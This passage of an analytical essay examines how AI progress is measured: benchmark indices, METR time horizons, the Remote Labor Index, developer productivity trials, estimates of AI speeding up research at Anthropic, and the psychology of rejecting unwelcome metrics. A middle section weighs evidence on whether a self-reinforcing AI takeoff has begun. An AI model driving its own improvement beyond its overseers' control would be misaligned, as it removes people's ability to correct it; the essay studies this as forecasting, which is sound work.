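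The index built by the research group Epoch AI already looks like a straight line. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lewis gives its formula as

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 2 into 88% and −1 into 27%. On a benchmark with α_b equal to 1, a model scoring 88% is therefore 3 units more capable than one scoring 27%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

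The size of the steps depends on σ. Under the logistic curve, the step from 88% to 99% is about 30% bigger than the step from 50% to 88%. If Epoch AI had used the bell curve, which often fits such data about as well, the two steps would be almost equal. Lewis considers this the smaller problem, since any reasonable curve gives the same broad picture.

He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Researchers keep writing new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, AI progress could be slowing while scores kept climbing at the usual rate, and if each covered a wider range, progress could be speeding up without scores climbing any faster. The formula can tell these cases apart only because it assumes the curves share a shape, and without that assumption the scores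 can only rank the models by ability.

Lewis therefore considers the index and the time horizon to be the same graph with different vertical scales. The horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of a system's total score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in the score produces an exponential rise in the horizon. People who disagree about whether AI progress is "linear" or "exponential" can therefore be disagreeing about which scale to use.

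This is a strong argument against statements about the size of a leap in capability, but a weaker one against the time horizon taken literally. Hours are a real unit with equal steps and a true zero, and they matter to a manager deciding whether to hand over a day's programming. It is meaningful to say that the length of software task that AI completes in half of its attempts has doubled about every four months, but this doesn't mean that AI is becoming twice as capable every four months.

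### What happens to rankings

Ranking models is easier than measuring the gap between them. Lewis points out that if a higher score generally goes with greater ability, a model that scores higher is probably better, even if nobody can say by how much. METR's change of testing software in January 2026 provides a check. METR ran five systems on the same tasks with the old and new software, and got these time horizons in minutes.

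| System | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 1.3 times o3's in one column and 2.1 times in the other.

Rankings are unreliable for systems that score close together. On a benchmark of 500 independent questions, a score of about 70% has a standard error of roughly 2 points from the choice of questions alone, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of nearly 3. A 2-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one system is better, though the error is smaller if both systems answered the same questions and mostly failed the same ones. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model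 benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models. It also found weaknesses in how the studies defined what they were measuring and how they chose tasks.

A ranking can't show speed either. If a company holds back a much stronger model for a year and then releases it, the top of the ranking rises by one place, but releasing the same progress in a hundred small steps would raise it by a hundred places.

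Score ceilings can make AI progress look slower than it is. When leading systems all get 95% on a benchmark, their scores have little room to rise even if the systems keep improving, so a flat line near 100% is not evidence that progress has stalled.

### When benchmarks agree with each other

Agreement among benchmarks is reassuring only if they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Believers often reply that many benchmarks, built by different people, all show fast improvement. A critic of METR's graph, replying to readers in the AI publication Transformer, argues that these benchmarks could share the same faults. The critic says that many of the other time horizons also use guessed human times and tasks unlike real work, and that the leading companies train their systems aggressively for all of them. Lewis similarly thinks a shared fault could explain why both the Epoch index and the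 time horizon appeared to speed up in 2024.

The objection is valid but limited. The OPERA experiment had the same problem, since timing twenty more neutrinos with the same faulty clock could not reveal the error. A better check would be a measure based on tasks that benchmark authors did not write.

### Checks against paid work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It measures the percentage of real, paid freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

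These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI is improving only on artificial tests. Someone who believed in October 2025 that benchmark gains would not carry over to paid work should have expected the index to stay in single figures for years. The index also shares few of METR's weaknesses, because it doesn't require timing humans and it compares AI's work with work a person was paid to do.

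Even so, Lewis's problem returns when anyone tries to say how big the improvement was. Between the two dates the success rate rose about 17-fold, the odds of success rose about 27-fold, and the failure rate fell by two-fifths. All three figures are correct, so a writer can pick whichever suits the story. A safer description is that the best system still fails on more than half the projects, and that thirteen months earlier it failed on nearly all of them. Freelance projects are also a selected kind of work, because a client can describe them in a brief and accept or refuse the result. That is not true of running a team or deciding what a laboratory should study.

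In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues instead that benchmarks overstate the length of the tasks AI can complete in practice. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about the research tasks AI completes inside the two companies. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of early September 2026, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's estimate. That implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks that a machine can mark.

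The comparison has weak points, some of which Naam discusses himself. He takes the long horizons from an extrapolation that converts Epoch index scores into horizons, not from METR's measurements, and the conversion could introduce errors. Some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anybody. The comparison also uses the 80% horizon, the less dependable figure. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. But even if correcting that error narrowed the gap tenfold, a gap of about 13 times would remain, so real research tasks are probably a good deal harder for AI than test tasks that take people equally long.

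A constant gap like this would delay any milestone without changing the rate of progress. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company cannot establish that. If the gap keeps widening for another year, forecasters should stop treating METR's doubling time as the speed of progress on real research.

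### Order, direction, rate and date

Forecasters use these indicators to support four kinds of claim, and the evidence is not equally good for each.

Time horizons are very good for ranking models when the difference between them is large. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the bottom of that range is almost exactly its central estimate for Opus 4.5. Those figures alone barely separate the two models, but Opus 4.6's lead is more certain than they suggest, because both models attempted many of the same tasks and an unlucky choice of tasks would have affected both.

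The safest conclusion from these indicators is that AI is improving. The time horizon, the Epoch index and the Remote Labor Index have all risen, and the measurements would have to contain several unrelated mistakes for AI to have stalled or declined.

A rate of AI improvement is defensible if its conditions are stated. On software tasks that a computer can mark, AI's time horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. Errors in the human completion times make little difference to that figure. Choosing different tasks or a different starting year matters more, and gives doubling times from 89 to 196 days. There is no comparable rate for work that needs judgement, and no reason to assume it would be the same.

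One forecast shows how useful the trend can be within those limits. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. In March, she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too cautious, since Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. If growth had continued from there, doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have passed 40 hours around September. She had relied on the slower long-run trend, and the faster recent one would have given a better forecast. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because METR had so few tasks long enough to test such a system.

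Predicting dates is much harder. Suppose a forecaster in early 2026 wanted to know when the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work. The answer depends on the doubling time and on where Opus 4.6's true horizon falls within METR's margin of error. The table gives the wait in months.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
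| 5.3 hours | 15 | 21 | 32 |
| 12 hours | 11 | 16 | 24 |
| 66 hours | 4 | 6 | 9 |

Even assuming the trend continues, the waits run from four months to almost three years. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data and found that they matched it equally well but gave very different forecasts. For example, in one forecast every doubling might take 131 days, while in another the first takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After two doublings they differ by only 13 days. But the shrinking intervals add up to 131 ÷ 0.1, or 1,310 days, so in the second forecast the horizon becomes infinite in about three and a half years. In the first, it has by then grown about a thousandfold, from 12 hours to roughly six years of a person's work.

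A forecaster then has to decide which time horizon would matter. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, used METR's measurements to predict when an AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does. They also report that people disagree strongly about how much to expect the trend to bend upwards, and that this disagreement alone can lead to vastly different predictions. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

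## Do measures of AI speeding up AI research show that a takeoff has begun?

Research acceleration is how much faster AI research goes because researchers use AI. Measures of it are good evidence that at least one leading company, Anthropic, now improves its models faster than it did in 2025. They don't yet show that a takeoff has begun, because a one-time gain from better tools would produce much the same readings. The most dramatic figures, such as the amount of code each engineer produces, are the least useful.

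### Developers who felt faster but were slower

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up, while their time records showed that it had slowed them down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

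Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. METR finalized the list before the coin flips so that AI could change how long a job took but not what counted as a job. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or code changes, both of which AI can raise without getting more done, for example by making the code longer.

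The developers completed 136 jobs with AI and 110 without. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

The developers could not tell whether AI had helped them, even though they were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

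Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, several of which would have been flaws in the trial. Cheating was rare, with 3 cases in 54 screen recordings. Developers who used similar code editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor was not the cause. The tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure adjusts for this, while the raw averages differed by 34%.

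Becker and colleagues found some evidence for five explanations of the result. The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have kept using it when it didn't help. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and much of the knowledge about them was unwritten. AI's suggestions were also unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44% of them and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI's work. The evidence was unclear on ten other explanations, including that developers overused AI because they knew they were in a study. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, and the researchers warned against applying the result to other programmers or later AI systems.

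### How the trial stopped working

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable. Among the returning developers, jobs took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, jobs took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

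More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take 5 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 1 hour each. Doing all ten takes 50 hours by hand and 38 with AI, a saving of 24%. But if the developer submits only the seven jobs that AI doesn't help with, the trial shows no saving.

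Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each job took. Others were less likely to finish jobs they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those jobs.

METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It thought its estimates of the speedup were probably too low. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the same work more boldly, as a sign that recent models "cause material acceleration". The cautious wording fits the data better, since both intervals include zero effect.

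METR's early 2025 finding that AI slowed programmers down still holds for the people and tools it studied, but it is poor evidence that AI still does so in late 2026. The trial assumed that developers would submit a fair sample of their work, which stopped being true once they came to rely on AI. Their refusal to work without AI is not good evidence that it speeds them up, because developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

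The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports. Anthropic has reported that heavy users of its AI thought it made them about twice as productive, and *wunan's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, cites the trial as a reason to disbelieve them. The developers in the trial took about 1.5 times as long as they thought (1.19 ÷ 0.80). If the same error applied at Anthropic, people who felt twice as fast would be about 1.3 times as fast. But one trial of 16 people isn't enough to correct everyone else's estimates, and the error may have shrunk as the tools improved. METR relied partly on its earlier research when it judged a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence about risk (METR 2026).

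### Different measures of the speed-up

The main measures available in late 2026 count quite different things.

| Measure | Reading | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | Over 45 times the 2024 level | Amount of code contributed per day |
| Share of Anthropic's research led by its AI model, Claude | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Work that AI leads while people supervise |
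| Polls of Anthropic's staff | 12 times faster | How much faster people feel |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | About twice the earlier pace | How fast the company's models improve on well-specified tasks |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | No significant speed-up | How fast Google's models improve |

The figure for code comes from an Anthropic securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

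The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records. Claude studied how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

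This index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude-led tasks had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be smaller if Claude leads tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The company's own product also produced the ratings, which matters less for the rise since February than for the level, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout.

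The staff polls were informal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's employees voted with emoji in a chat channel, and that METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Google DeepMind's internal index of capability is closer to what forecasters want to know. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that the index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

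A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements could both be true if the change was very recent or if AI only helped maintain the old pace. The index is better evidence because the interview gives no checkable rate.

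### Why counting code overstates the gain

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. By the third quarter the figure was over 45. The two figures may not count code in exactly the same way. But if merged code were a good measure of research speed, Anthropic's research would have sped up more than fivefold in one quarter.

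In METR's first trial, when developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a job would take, but the AI tools made the jobs take 19% longer. Measuring productivity by lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain even though the work had slowed down.

Research also involves work that faster coding doesn't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours: 40 writing code, 30 deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and 30 waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes coding 8 times as fast, coding takes 5 hours and the whole project takes 65, so research goes 1.54 times as fast (100 ÷ 65). If coding becomes 45 times as fast, research goes 1.64 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast.

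This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mixture of work. If they did, the amount of code per engineer would also have risen only 1.64 times, but Anthropic reports a 45-fold increase. Each project must therefore contain about 27 times as much code as it used to in this example. Some of the extra code is probably valuable, since one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Some of the extra code may just be a longer way of doing the same job.

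The gain is larger if extra code can replace other work, as when a team tries ten versions of an idea instead of debating which is best. In a standard economic model of this, research output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6. Eight times as much code then gives 2.3 times as much research (8^0.4), and 45 times as much code gives 4.6 times as much. Thomas Kwa of METR applied models of this general kind to the eightfold figure and found that researchers' output had more than doubled under all of them, if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one (Kwa 2026). Kwa noted that others at METR disagree.

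The same 45-fold rise in code could therefore mean that research is 1.6 or 4.6 times as fast, and neither figure accounts for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Evidence from other software firms suggests a figure near the low end. Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck calculation gives this 30% increase if coding used to take 36% of the time needed for a release, since 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) is 1.3. Checking the code may be one bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers in which review time and bugs grew several times faster than individual output.

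Epoch AI measures programming output in hours of engineer time, a better unit than lines of code. For each change to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to make it without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor's output would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This measure corrects for long-winded code, but it still counts work that nobody would have thought worth doing by hand.

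### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup of around 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them.

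Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up.

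Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. METR is a fairly trustworthy source, since it took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, which were slightly less convenient for Anthropic than the company's own public statement. In August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculations, one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same document implied a factor of 1.97.

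The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the company's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the scale itself. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint that the steps on such scales are not guaranteed to be equal therefore matters here, because choosing a different reasonable scale can remove most of the measured acceleration.

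METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to 1.2 times the old one without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If the pace has risen to only 1.4 times the old one, which is METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers, AI makes progress about 1.3 times as fast by the same calculation.

A change in training methods is a good rival explanation for the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents were not good enough. Anthropic's trend had one similar break, in late 2025, which may have come from adopting the same training methods later. If so, it isn't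 evidence that AI is speeding up research.

An industry can also appear to accelerate when a faster-growing company overtakes a slower-growing one. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even though neither company's growth does.

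METR partly accepts the rival explanation, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI only by October 2026, and some of its evidence for that is in the material Anthropic removed.

The shape of the rise is uncertain too. METR concluded from the scores of unreleased models that a single jump could not explain the data. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. The slope after the jump matters more for forecasting than the jump itself, because a company can make a single jump without speeding up its later research.

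### Wrong estimates of computing power

To tell whether better research or more computing power made a model stronger, outsiders need to know how much computing went into training it. Anthropic usually keeps this secret, so outsiders estimate it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. He said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes a later clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning.

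Suppose a new model is as strong as its predecessor would have been with 12 times as much computing power. If outsiders think the company used 4 times as much, they credit better methods with the remaining factor of 3. If the company actually used 1.5 times as much, better methods contributed a factor of 8. Overestimating the computing power used therefore makes research look less productive than it is.

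A steady error would cancel out when forecasters compare two periods, as it does with inflation figures. Kaplan's statement shows that the estimates for 2026 were too high, but doesn't by itself show that progress in methods has accelerated. METR provides better evidence on that question, because it saw Anthropic's internal figures and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration.

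Kaplan also published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The trend could help test nostalgebraist's explanation. Loss should have kept falling at its old rate if only reinforcement learning improved in late 2025, but should have begun to fall faster if AI was speeding up research of every kind.

### What a takeoff would look like

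Research would speed up when a company first adopted capable AI, whether the cause was heavier use of tools or the start of a takeoff. In a takeoff driven by AI research, each improvement in AI would also make the next one arrive sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes this as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. The loop can weaken at any step, for example if researchers have too few chips to test their ideas.

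In the table below, the old pace of progress is 1 and the present pace is 2. The second row assumes that the pace doubles each time AI advances by an amount that used to take two years.

| | Now | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tools, no feedback | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feedback from AI to research | 2 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

A true figure of 3 today would not have surprised METR. It would therefore be hard to tell the two rows apart with a second assessment in six months, but it should be easy with one after a year.

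The same reasoning limits how far METR's result should move anyone's forecast. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that a self-reinforcing takeoff had begun, and thought a reading of about 2 had a 50% chance if it had begun and a 40% chance if companies were only using better tools. That reading should raise their 20% to 24%. If a reading above 5 a year later were 20 times as likely in a takeoff, it would raise the probability from 24% to 86%. If a reading still near 2 were six times as likely without a takeoff, it would lower the probability from 24% to about 5%.

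Davidson raised his own estimates more than this. He thinks the assessment strongly supports an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately supports the view that progress would then explode. In his view, a doubling of the pace rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from helping, though a shortage may still do so later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the details of that analysis too.

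Crossing Anthropic's own warning threshold would not show that a takeoff had begun either, though it would be a reasonable trigger for caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will consider progress "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, and the company says it may do so imminently. But a steady pace of 2 with no feedback would also cross it, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below it.

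A fair test also has to separate AI's contribution from growth in computing power, since a company that keeps buying chips can accelerate its research even if AI isn't contributing to it. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Separating the two is difficult because some new methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Progress that relies on such methods would slow if computing power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, based on his guess about how companies measure their progress, and asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

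If AI assistance is driving the acceleration, other developers that use comparable AI in their research should speed up too, including those that adopted reasoning models early. Google DeepMind's index has held steady, which is some evidence against a general takeoff so far, though the company may rely on AI less than Anthropic does or measure progress on a different scale.

An AI company could also adapt one of the experiments METR is considering, which assigns each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. The company could give a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a few months before the rest. Comparing how much each team improved the company's models, under equal computing budgets, would show how much the new model speeds up research. A speedup that grew with each new model would be direct evidence of the feedback that a takeoff requires.

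## How can a justified rejection of a metric be told from a motivated one?

Every indicator of AI progress has real faults, so a forecaster who dislikes a reading can nearly always find a respectable reason to ignore it. Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Justified and motivated rejections therefore both come with plausible reasons, but a forecaster making a motivated rejection would not apply the same reasons to a welcome reading.

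### Harsher marks for unwelcome studies

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 Stanford students two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. One study found that it deterred murder and the other found that it didn't. One study used murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the researchers varied which method went with which result so that neither result always came from the better method. The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8.

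Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online in 2014 with 118 people and got the same pattern.

| Average rating of the study that found | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| No deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Some of this could be reasonable, since a person with good independent grounds for a belief should be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. The more famous claim from 1979 was that mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. Supporters said the two studies had made them 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

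That claim has held up badly. The students were estimating their own change of mind, and the experiment had no control group. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people judged unwelcome evidence harshly, but the polarisation they saw was in people's own reports of how their views had changed. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarisation happens but is infrequent.

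Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned 686 people to read different combinations of studies for and against deterrence. According to corrected figures in a later *Errata* note, replacing two studies that found no deterrence with two that found it would raise support for the death penalty by about 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. The opponents' figure has the same sign as the supporters', but it combines two effects, neither statistically significant. *Confronting Core Issues* describes similar results from other recent experiments, including one on more than 50 political claims in which corrections generally made people's beliefs more accurate.

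People can therefore rate a study poorly and still move towards its conclusion. Someone who writes a scathing critique of METR's time horizons chart may have quietly shortened their AI timelines because of it. Their forecasts from before and after the chart came out are better evidence of how they treated it than the tone of the critique.

Researchers disagree about why people discount unwelcome evidence. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2018), proposes that a "psychological immune system" protects people's sense of themselves. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that people have limited time and rely on the evidence that comes to mind most easily, which is often the evidence that first led them to the belief. He also cites experiments in which small payments for correct answers made political partisans' answers more moderate, so some stubborn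 answers may be a way of showing support for a side. If Haydar is right, a forecaster can treat evidence unevenly without wanting any particular conclusion, so examining what the forecaster did is more useful than guessing at their motives.

### Stopping at the expected answer

The way people search for faults can bias them even if they judge each fault fairly. In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper. Some believed the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others believed it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. According to an account by the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the people hoping for green waited much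 longer before accepting the result.

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, looked for the same habit in data analysis. They showed applicants for research jobs at the World Bank six real trials of a teaching method, all with positive results, and then had them analyse data from an invented trial of a similar method. The data used 99 for missing test scores, so anyone who forgot to remove the 99s got a false result. The first false result was randomly set to be either positive, in line with the real trials, or negative. With the 99s removed, the method had almost no effect.

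Among the 788 applicants in the main analysis, 7.8% of those who first saw the expected false result caught the mistake. The rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher when the result was surprising. This is fairly weak evidence. The comparison the researchers planned in advance gave a difference of 1 point with a standard error of 2, and the firmer 1.4-point figure comes from a comparison they thought of afterwards. The difference is also small in practice, since more than 90% of the mistakes would go uncaught either way. Applicants with stronger coding skills caught more mistakes but showed no sign of being less biased.

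Professional physicists have shown the habit in more consequential work. Their measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 agreed closely and were all too low (Isaac 2022, *Escape from Zanzibar*).

| Measurement | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 |
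| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |
| Value adopted in 1957 | 299,792.5 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the earlier measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty. He later noticed that eight results from four different methods had agreed with one another twice as well as their margins of error implied. He suggested that an experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for errors until the result comes close to that value, and then stops looking.

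Birge himself had contributed to the problem by splitting the 1935 data into good and bad observations and calculating the uncertainty from only the good ones. All the data together give an uncertainty of 13.3, which puts the modern value less than one and a half standard deviations away. Wartime engineers who guided bombers by radar were among the first to notice the error, because the official speed of light gave them wrong distances.

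*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2012) examines how well physicists had estimated their own errors. The blog Overcoming Bias gives some of its figures. 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a range that should have missed only 2%. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. This overconfidence doesn't show that anyone wanted a particular answer, and physicists had little reason to want light to travel at one speed instead of another. Likewise, an analyst who looks for bugs only when a new AI model falls off the trend line would make the trend look smoother than it is, whatever they hoped to find.

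### Inventing a story that fits both

People also protect a belief by adding a new assumption. In *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024) repeated an unpublished study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They showed 119 people a personality sketch of a student called Tom W., which a psychologist had written from tests "of uncertain validity" and which described him as orderly, dull and unsympathetic to others. The participants then learned that Tom was training to teach disabled children, and explained how this fitted with the sketch.

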